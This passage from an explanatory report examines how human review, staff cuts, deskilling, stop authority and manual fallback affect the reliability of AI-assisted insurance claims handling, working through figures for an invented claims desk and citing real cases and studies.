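| d′ is steady, but c is far from its best value | Targets, workload or fear of blame | Change the working conditions |
| Detection falls late in the shift | Fatigue | Shorten review periods or reduce the load |
| The AI makes a new kind of error or many more errors | A new model, a new policy or different claims | Restore the earlier version or withdraw the AI from those claims |

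To tell the first two results apart, the desk has to test its reviewers without the AI, as the EDPS recommends doing periodically. Those tests also measure the reviewers' own error rate, which the desk needs to decide whether to withdraw the AI altogether. In the riskiest fifth of claims, the AI is wrong 14% of the time. If reviewers catch 60% of those errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations, 7.3% of final decisions are wrong. Suppose that the same people are wrong on 5% of these claims when they decide alone. To do as well with the AI, they would have to catch 77% of its errors while still wrongly changing only 2% of its correct recommendations. If redesign and retraining cannot achieve that, the desk should stop using the AI for these claims, unless the time it saves is worth the extra mistakes to customers as well as to the company.

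The desk should act on some failures without waiting for a sample. If reviewers approve a payment to the wrong account because of a software fault that could affect thousands of other payments, the desk should stop the system that day. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Its quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team returned to the earlier version within 24 hours. A company can do this quickly if it has kept an earlier version, but to withdraw the AI from a type of claim it needs handlers who can decide those claims themselves.

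## What cutting staff does to process reliability

Companies often expect to recover the cost of an AI system by employing fewer of the handlers who could decide claims without it. Whether errors then increase depends on how accurate the AI is and which checks the staff cuts remove.

### Errors before and after a cut

Suppose that before the invented claims desk had AI, human handlers decided its 10,000 monthly claims and got 5% of them wrong. A separate checker caught 70% of the errors, which left 150 undetected each month. The AI makes fewer errors, but if reviewers catch 60% of them, 160 still get through. The table also includes correct decisions that a checker wrongly changes, based on the desk's 2% false override rate wherever a person checks.

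| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors nobody catches | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers and a checker | 500 | 150 | 190 | 3.40% |
| AI and reviewers who catch 60% | 400 | 160 | 192 | 3.52% |
| AI and reviewers who catch 14% | 400 | 344 | 192 | 5.36% |
| AI alone | 400 | 400 | 0 | 4.00% |

If the company removes the check along with the handlers, uncaught errors rise from 150 to 400, even though the AI's error rate is 4% and the handlers' is 5%. A manager who compared only those two rates would expect a fifth fewer errors. Without reviewers, the AI would have to be wrong on only 1.5% of claims to keep uncaught errors at 150.

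Dismissing reviewers who catch 60% of errors would cost the desk a net $41,600 a month, according to the formula for the value of a review. Dismissing reviewers who catch only 14% would save money, but the company might gain more by improving how they review. Anthropic's testers blocked about that share of dangerous commands.

A smaller staff can produce fewer wrong decisions. If two reviewers check only the riskiest fifth of claims and catch 60% of the errors there, 232 errors get through and the reviewers wrongly change about 34 correct recommendations. The residual error rate is then 2.66%, lower than in any row of the table. This result requires that the desk rank its claims well and that two people can do the work.

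### Why a second check adds less than expected

A company that removes one check may rely on another to catch the same errors. If the first check misses 40% of errors and the second misses 30% when it works alone, the two together miss 12% (40% × 30%) only if they are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error the first missed than one the first caught.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants can adjust for this with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in full in 1983. It defines five levels of dependence between two human actions. In the table, N is the second check's miss rate when it works alone, here 30%. The last column starts from the AI's 400 monthly errors, of which the first check misses 160.

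| Dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | With N = 30% | Errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 30% | 48 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 33.5% | 54 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 40% | 64 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 65% | 104 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 160 |

Under the formula for high dependence, if the first check misses an error, there is a one-in-two chance that the second is certain to miss it too; otherwise, the second check is independent of the first. At moderate dependence, the one-in-two chance falls to one in seven. Analysts choose the level by judging how closely the two checks are connected, for example whether the same person does both or whether both rely on the same information. The weights come from expert judgement about plant operators, so for office work they are a rough guide to the size of the problem.

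Checks can be dependent even if the reviewers never meet, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of all errors are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 50% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Each reviewer misses 30% of errors overall. But five out of six errors that the first reviewer misses are hard, so the second reviewer misses 43% of the errors the first one missed, which is slightly above THERP's moderate level of dependence.

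Sharing an AI summary increases the dependence between the reviewers' misses. If the summary omits the evidence for 80 of the 400 errors, neither reviewer can catch those 80 without opening the file. A second reviewer who could catch 70% of all errors working alone from that summary would miss 56% of the errors the first reviewer missed. A third person reading only the same summary would not catch any of the 80 either.

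An AI that checks another AI can repeat its mistakes. If both use the same model and the same outdated policy wording, and the first wrongly decides that a burst pipe is not covered, the checker will probably agree. It is therefore sensible to start by assuming that their errors are highly dependent. The errors should be less dependent if the checker is a different model that works from the original documents and does not see the first one's answer, though it may still have learned similar mistakes from similar training data.

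The desk can measure how far the two checks tend to miss the same errors by passing seeded errors through both. Suppose the first check misses 24 of 60 and the second misses 16 of those 24. The second check's miss rate on errors the first has missed is then 67% (95% interval about 47% to 82%), well above its 30% miss rate alone. In that case the company should plan for around 104 errors getting through, rather than the 48 expected from multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates.

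Removing a second check also does less harm when that check is highly dependent on the first. Removing an independent second check adds 112 uncaught errors a month, while removing a highly dependent one adds 56. Before dismissing the second reviewer, the company could try making the check more independent by hiding the first reviewer's decision and replacing the shared summary with the original file.

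### What headcount figures leave out

The plan to keep two reviewers for the riskiest fifth of claims assumed six minutes per review, which is the average for all claims. Risky claims usually take longer. If a simple claim takes four minutes and a risky one takes 14, the 2,000 risky claims need 467 hours of review a month, not 200. The desk would need four reviewers at 97% load or five at 78%. A company that cut staff in proportion to the number of claims would have dismissed at least two people too many.

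IBM's AskHR, an assistant that answers employees' personnel questions, divides work in a similar way. It resolves 94% of routine queries and leaves 6% to people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* lists ethical judgements, exceptions, conflicts and layoffs among the remaining cases, and describes IBM as a partial success for automation rather than a reversal. If each of these cases took ten times as long as a routine query, the 6% would make up 39% of the original workload. The 94% is not an accuracy rate, because an employee may accept a wrong answer and never ask again.

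Staff also repair errors that nobody records. A handler who notices a missing policy number phones the customer and completes the file before it reaches the next stage. The AI's 4% error rate may therefore depend on files that staff have already corrected. If it rose to 5% after those staff left, reviewers with the same 60% detection rate would miss 200 errors a month instead of 160.

People who read claims all day may notice that something has changed before it appears in a report. For example, a handler may spot the same spelling mistake in invoices from three different builders, although each invoice looks plausible by itself. An AI that decides each claim separately won't compare invoices from different claims unless someone has designed it to do so.

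Experienced staff know things that are not written down. A claims handler, for instance, may know that one surveyor's estimates always leave out the cost of drying a building, and correct for it. An AI trained on the written procedures will not learn this, and neither will a new reviewer who relies on them.

### Commonwealth Bank, Ford and Klarna

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs as it moved some tasks to AI (Reuters, 2025). The bank had introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's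 workplace tribunal.

In August, the bank reversed the decision, saying that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review. It let the affected employees keep their roles, move to other roles or leave voluntarily (iTnews, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

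The bank therefore admitted misjudging how many people it needed, which is different from admitting that the bot gave customers wrong answers, although EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* describes the bank's AI as "unable to cope". The bank reversed its decision within weeks, so there is no long record of how the service would have performed without the 45 people. The case is better evidence that employees may know about a rising workload that is missing from a planning document.

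Ford's case concerns quality more directly. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the carmaker had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Ford says it brought in 350 experienced engineers over three years. They run mandatory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. Ford's executives partly blamed the problem on knowledge lost when experienced engineers left. Much of that knowledge was undocumented and never reached the data used to train the AI, Jacobs explains in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*.

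In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of car quality during the first three months of ownership. The engineers may have contributed a lot to this, but Ford also set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests. It uses an AI vision system to check assembly work in 33 plants. Ford's quality therefore improved with both more experienced people and extensive automation.

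Ford does less well on recalls and still has more of them than any other carmaker in America. Galhotra argues that stricter standards also reveal faults in earlier models, including some that nobody has reported. If so, recalls could stay high even as new cars improve, and outsiders will have to wait to see whether the improvement lasts.

It is also unclear whether Ford dismissed these engineers because of AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company was vague about why experienced staff had left, and that the 350 include people it newly hired or promoted. The headline on Hill (2026), in *AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion*, was that Ford had rehired 300 veteran engineers, which makes the case sound simpler than it was.

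There is less evidence on Klarna, a Swedish payments company. EMARKETER, citing Forbes, reports that Klarna rehired employees after its AI customer service worsened the user experience. Forkast reports that the chief executive conceded the company "went too far" with AI customer service. Neither account gives error rates from before and after the change, so the return to human agents shows that management was dissatisfied but not how much quality fell.

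### What the rehiring surveys count

Much of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell to employers. Robert Half is a staffing firm, Orgvue sells workforce planning software, and SHL sells tests for hiring and assessing staff. All three benefit if employers believe that others cut staff too hastily, though this does not make their figures wrong.

Reports differ on what Robert Half's best-known figure measures. Its *Navigating the AI era* says that 32% of employers who had eliminated positions after introducing AI later restored them. But its *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions and later restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers. EMARKETER interprets it that way, and IBTimes UK gives both versions in the same article.

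The narrower reading is more likely, because a Robert Half executive gave it to the American TV station WPXI and the firm's Canadian survey also counted only employers who had made cuts. If a fifth of all employers had cut positions because of AI, 32% of that fifth would be only about 6% of all employers. A fifth is realistic for at least one field, since 20% of customer service leaders told Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, that they had reduced agent numbers because of AI.

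The Canadian survey also asked employers why they brought jobs back. In HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 38% of employers said that AI had needed more human oversight and quality control than they expected, and 36% said that the role required knowledge or context the AI could not replace. However, 38% said that demand had grown, and rehiring for that reason does not necessarily mean the original cut was a mistake.

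Orgvue (2025) reported that 39% of business leaders had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of those, 55% (about 21% of all leaders surveyed) admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. They may have regretted whom they dismissed or how they did it, rather than the loss of a human check on the work. A later Orgvue survey of 300 American HR managers found that 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in expectation of AI savings rehired staff. This finding is separate from Robert Half's, which is also 32%.

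The later survey also casts doubt on how many cuts AI caused. According to HRTechEdge, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring. Nearly 69% of HR leaders said companies were using AI to support or rationalise wider changes. If an employer cut jobs to save money and blamed AI, rehiring after the economy improves is not evidence about the AI's performance.

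According to *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026), SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the US and the UK, and 16% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. The survey left out people who were still unemployed, so it could understate the problem. But the 16% figure is hard to reconcile with employers' answers in McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, where only 14% of respondents reported any AI-related reduction in their workforce over the previous year. Some of SHL's respondents may have meant that AI took over only part of their work.

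Gartner has made three forecasts that people can easily mistake for one:

- Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027, half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans.
- In February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027, half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles.
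- In September 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029, employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off and replaced with AI.

All three figures are forecasts. The first counts plans, the second counts companies and the third counts employees, so a company that dismissed 100 people and rehired one would count fully towards the second but hardly at all towards the third.

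Rehiring is a poor measure of reliability. A company may bring people back because customers dislike talking to a bot, even if its answers are correct. It might also leave posts empty while errors accumulate unnoticed because nobody is there to find them.

### Cuts that held

Most companies have not had to reverse job cuts, because they have made few. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, more than twice the share that later reported a reduction. Two-thirds saw little or no AI-related change in total employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted enterprise AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this does not show that AI caused the growth.

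A Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue found a much higher figure, with 80% of companies that had piloted AI or autonomous technology having reduced their workforce (Fortune, 2026). But many had made cuts regardless of their use of AI, so the figure does not measure how many jobs AI replaced. Gartner (2026) concluded that such layoffs may free up budget but do not deliver returns. That conclusion concerns financial results, and a cut can fail to pay off without causing more errors.

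Some cuts appear to last. If Robert Half's narrower reading is right, about two-thirds of the employers who eliminated positions had not restored them at the time of its survey. Careerminds, which sells workforce-planning tools and career support for dismissed employees, surveyed 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. According to People Matters, 21.4% said automation had fully replaced the roles, while more than half said the AI needed significantly more human oversight than they had expected. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* adds that 32.9% had lost critical skills and 28.1% said their remaining staff could not fill the gap.

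These surveys record opinions about layoffs. There is less evidence on error rates, and some of it supports relying less on people. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise as human review decreased. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that a recent model would be more accurate alone than people making every decision with its advice. A company that removed people from a task like that might reduce its errors, but it would need evidence from its own cases to know whether claims are such a task.

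### A checklist before cutting staff

A company should begin by listing the checks that would disappear, including those that are not in anyone's job description. It can then estimate what each one catches and decide what would reveal a decline. For the claims desk, the list might look like this:

| Check that would disappear | How to find out what it catches | What would show a decline |
|---|---|---|
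| Review of each AI recommendation | Seeded errors and correct control cases | More errors in blind second reviews |
| Second approval of large payments | Seeded errors that the first check missed | More overpayments that surface later |
| Informal repair of files | Handlers log every correction for two weeks | More incomplete files and repeat calls |
| Noticing unusual patterns | Records of who first reported past faults | Faults that last longer before anyone reports them |
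| Advice from experienced colleagues | A log of the questions that others ask them | Longer reviews and more unresolved cases |

The company also needs to measure how long the cases that would remain take to handle. It should then repeat the residual error calculation with its measured figures, allowing for dependence between the remaining checks. If the plan works only with a detection rate that nobody has measured, the company does not yet know how the cut will affect the error rate.

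These measurements have to be made before the reviewers leave. Afterwards, nobody can establish how many errors they used to catch, and there will be no baseline to compare with a later rise in complaints. The baseline also has to include enough claims. The desk would need to recheck about 740 claims under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of confirming that uncaught errors have risen from 1.6% of claims to 4%, even if the second review found every error.

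The safest way to make the comparison is to run a trial before cutting any staff. For a month, the desk could assign a random half of the claims to the smaller team and handle the rest under the current arrangement. It should decide beforehand how large an increase in errors would lead it to cancel the cut, and correct any wrong decisions it finds. The reviewers freed by the trial would have time to do the second reviews.

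## Keeping the skills and staff to run without the AI

Reviewers can stay in their jobs and still lose the ability to decide a case without the AI. Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose their skills in this way. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

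### Does skill fade when AI helps?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. After that, doctors used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

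This was an observational study, and the clinics' caseload grew while it was under way. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, about half of which used AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not rule out that the larger caseload contributed to it.

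Another of their results makes the decline harder to interpret. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help.

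A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
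|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, so any deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline.

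Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. This is a reason to test people's unaided skill rather than assume it has already declined.

Research on pilots suggests which skills to test. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Claims handling is almost entirely this kind of thinking, so a handler who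 can still fill in every form may have forgotten what to look for in a plumber's report.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that experienced workers lose their skills.

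### Learning a job with AI

People who have never done the work unaided have no skill to lose, so for them the question is whether they can learn it with AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers had to complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

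The developers who used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which anyone reviewing AI-written code has to do. Those without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four developers who let it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what the developers would remember a month later.

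Other trials point in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- In a trial with about 1,000 school pupils, a standard GPT-4 tutor raised scores in maths practice by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. Pupils whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did not do detectably worse in the exam than those who had no AI.
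- In another trial, 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but learned neither more nor less.
- In a third, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had earlier had an assistant did better. Most of the gain remained a week later.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had learned with a code generator did about as well without it, including a week later.

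Fan concludes that the results vary with how much of the thinking the learner does, but that nobody has yet proved this causes the variation. The pattern is still a sensible basis for training. A new claims handler could decide each claim first and then use the AI's answer as feedback.

### Where future reviewers come from

If the AI takes the simple claims that handlers traditionally learn on, the insurer saves money now but trains nobody who can review the AI's work in five years.

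In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide models an economy in which young workers learn by working alongside experts, then become the experts the next generation learns from. Automating entry-level tasks raises output at once because experts can do more by themselves. But fewer young workers then acquire the experts' knowledge, and less of it reaches the generation after them. Ide roughly estimates that this could reduce long-run US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. AI that gives inexperienced workers expert advice could offset part of the loss, although it could also weaken their incentive to learn. These are model results, and they depend on how much of an expert's knowledge people can acquire only through practice.

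There is some evidence that young workers are already getting fewer of these jobs. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The paper did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

AI may not be the cause of this gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Hiring of software developers began to slow before most companies used generative AI. In the first version of their study, from 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms and found that the pattern also held outside the technology industry. Those results make a general downturn at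 certain firms a less likely explanation, but many firms could still have had a separate reason to cut junior office jobs in particular.

Why trainee jobs disappeared matters for predicting whether they will return, but losing them reduces the supply of future reviewers whatever the reason. Employment figures don't measure whether the young people who do have jobs are learning to work without AI.

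An insurer can calculate how many trainees it needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the claims desk's nine reviewers stay for six years on average and that a newcomer needs two years to learn to decide claims alone. The desk loses 1.5 reviewers a year, so it needs three people in training at any time. If a trainee takes 45 minutes per claim and works 120 hours a month, the three need 480 claims a month. The desk could therefore give 95% of its claims to the AI and still have enough left for training, if it keeps ordinary claims of every type for the trainees.

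### What it costs to keep people in practice

The table compares four remedies at the invented desk, where a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour. It assumes that a trainee's time costs $30 an hour, and that handling a claim by hand takes 30 minutes while reviewing the AI's recommendation takes six.

| Remedy | Monthly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work: ten claims per reviewer | 36 extra hours, $1,440 | Ten claims may be too few |
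| Rotation: a tenth of all hours spent on unaided claims | 86 extra hours, $3,456 | The desk has only 80 spare hours |
| Protected junior posts: three trainees | $10,800 | A competitor may hire them once they are trained |
| Simulation: four hours per reviewer each quarter | 12 hours, $480, plus preparing the cases | There is no real customer to question |

The trainees' whole wage counts as a training cost here because an experienced handler has to check every claim they process, and checking a claim takes about as long as reviewing the AI's recommendation would have.

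Unaided work keeps current reviewers familiar with ordinary claims, especially if the software assigns the claims at random so that nobody can pick the easy ones. It also keeps the desk's record of their unaided accuracy up to date. Simulation suits events too rare to practise on live claims, such as a flood or an organised fraud. Of these remedies, only junior posts produce new reviewers.

Using every measure except rotation would cost $12,720 a month, nearly a third of the $41,600 that review is worth to the desk. It would also raise the reviewers' load from 93% to 97%. A company that leaves this cost out of its business case for AI overestimates the savings.

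Nobody has established how much unaided practice a claims handler needs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, rotation or retraining when they miss seeded errors. The desk could start with ten unaided claims a month, test its reviewers without AI twice a year, and add more practice if they make more mistakes.

### Who may stop the AI

A team that can do the work by hand can stop the AI when something looks wrong and keep operating. It has to decide in advance who may stop the AI, so that a reviewer who notices a fault on a Friday evening doesn't have to find a director first.

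| Who | What they may do | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software | Halt all payments | Payouts reach the hourly limit |
| Any reviewer | Stop the AI for one type of claim for half a day | Two wrong recommendations with the same apparent cause |
| The shift manager | Stop the AI completely | A payment to a wrong account, or an unexplained jump in refusals |
| A risk manager outside the desk | Restart the AI | Someone has found the cause, and the AI has passed a test on claims with known answers |

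Stopping the AI is deliberately easier than restarting it. If claims and review hours are spread evenly over a 30-day month, about 167 claims arrive in half a day, and the reviewers can decide 36 of them by hand. A mistaken half-day stop would therefore leave about 131 claims waiting, which the desk could clear in about five days using its spare hours. If a fault raised the AI's error rate from 4% to 30%, letting it run for the same half day would add about 17 uncaught errors, costing roughly $8,700.

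Staff need a set number of refusals at which to act. If the AI normally refuses 12% of claims, it refuses about 40 of the 333 that arrive each day. Chance alone would very rarely push that above 58, so the shift manager could investigate at 50 and stop the AI at 58. After a storm the types of claim change, so a high figure may not mean the AI is at fault.

A company can stop only the systems it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every AI agent from systems in which several organisations' agents interact and no single organisation can control them all. If an insurer's AI agent books repairs through a building firm's AI agent, stopping the insurer's agent does not cancel the bookings. The insurer needs a contract that sets out who at the building firm will cancel them and how quickly.

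After a stop, the desk has to deal with what the AI has already done:

1. Hold every payment and letter that has not yet gone out.
2. Use the log to list all claims that the AI handled since its last known good result.
3. Decide those claims again, starting with the customers whom a wrong refusal would harm most.
4. Pay any shortfalls, withdraw wrong letters and tell the customers what happened.

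This works only if the log records the versions of the AI and the policy wording, and the documents as they were when the AI read them. A short delay before each payment makes the first step more useful. Rollback can't help a customer who sold a damaged car cheaply after a wrong refusal, so an approval gate suits decisions like that better.

### When the provider switches the AI off

A company may also lose its AI without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

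Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 18 full days. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days and adds that customers using the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services would have to wait longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the government.

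Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so customers who had prepared to switch could have continued with an older one. Those who relied on Fable 5 alone had no AI. A business needs to test the replacement beforehand on claims with known answers. Using a model from another provider also protects against losing access to all of Anthropic's models, although both providers may rent servers from the same cloud service.

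Technical failures are usually much shorter. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours after new monitoring software overloaded the systems that manage its servers. An insurer can delay all but the most urgent claims for that long, so it needs a manual fallback mainly for interruptions that last days.

EU law requires financial companies, including most insurers, to plan for this. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, they must have continuity plans for their information technology and test them at least once a year. If an outside provider supports a critical or important function, the company also needs a plan for leaving that provider without disrupting its business. DORA doesn't require insurers to be able to process claims by hand, and it lets them set their own recovery targets. An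 insurer's plan could therefore formally meet the rules while relying on more manual capacity than the company has.

### Working through the backlog

The invented desk can calculate its real capacity. In the table, we assume the desk loses its AI for 18 days of a 30-day month and has no replacement.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the desk can decide by hand in a month | 1,080 hours ÷ 0.5 hours | 2,160 |
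| Claims that arrive in 18 days | 10,000 × 18 ÷ 30 | 6,000 |
| Claims decided by hand in 18 days | 2,160 × 18 ÷ 30 | 1,296 |
| Claims waiting when the AI returns | 6,000 − 1,296 | 4,704 |
| Time to review them with the AI | 4,704 × 0.1 hours | 470 hours |
| Time to clear them with 80 spare hours a month | 470 ÷ 80 | 5.9 months |

An interruption of less than three weeks would therefore affect the desk for almost six months. If the desk takes the oldest claims first, nobody has to wait that long for a decision. A claim that arrives on the day the AI returns would wait about 13 days, and later claims would wait progressively less. If the desk gave priority to new claims instead, some customers who had claimed during the interruption would wait the full six months.

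These figures assume that the reviewers have kept in practice. If they need 45 minutes per claim instead of 30, they decide only 864 claims in the 18 days and leave 5,136 waiting.

The desk would need 42 reviewers to keep up entirely by hand, and no insurer will keep 33 extra people idle in case its AI fails. It could instead keep a list of former handlers who now work in other departments. Ten of them, working the same hours as the reviewers, would decide another 1,440 claims during the interruption and shorten the recovery to about four months. They would also need regular practice. Without the former handlers, adding two temporary reviewers after the AI returns would cut the recovery from 5.9 months to about a month and a half. The desk can also suspend its scheduled unaided work for a while after the interruption, since everyone will have had plenty of practice.

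With capacity for about a fifth of the claims, the desk should rank them by the harm that waiting would cause, which often has little to do with their value. A family without heating should come before a business with a larger claim for a damaged sign. Claims with a legal deadline come next, followed by those that a handler can settle quickly. If a tenth of all claims are urgent, the 600 urgent claims that arrive in 18 days take 300 of the 648 hours available.

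Somebody also has to identify the urgent claims, because the AI is no longer reading them. Sorting 6,000 claims at one minute each would take 100 hours, and staff could decide 200 claims in that time. A few questions on the claim form, such as whether the customer can still live at home, would save most of that work.

### A drill with a pass mark

A drill tests whether the plan's figures are accurate. Once a year, the desk could switch off the AI and its summaries in a copy of the claims system and give each of the nine reviewers eight closed claims with known answers. The 72 claims should take 36 hours in total, which fits within a month's spare time. The organiser would start the drill by triggering one of the agreed stop signals, and would mix in some urgent claims and a few faulty decisions for the team to reverse.

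| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the signal to the stop | At most 15 minutes |
| Test payments that go out after the stop | None |
| Urgent claims that the team puts first | All of them |
| Time to decide all 72 claims | At most 40 hours in total |
| Wrong decisions | At most 7 of 72 |
| Faulty decisions that the team finds and corrects | All of them |

The limit of seven wrong decisions allows for bad luck. A team that normally gets 5% of claims wrong would stay within it 97% of the time, while a team whose error rate had risen to 15% would stay within it only 14% of the time. As with seeded errors, the result applies only to the team as a whole.

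The first drill can be announced, but later ones should come without warning and sometimes when the shift manager is away. If the team makes too many errors, the reviewers need more unaided practice and another drill soon afterwards. If the team is accurate but too slow, the desk should put the measured time into its continuity plan and recalculate how many former handlers it would have to call in.
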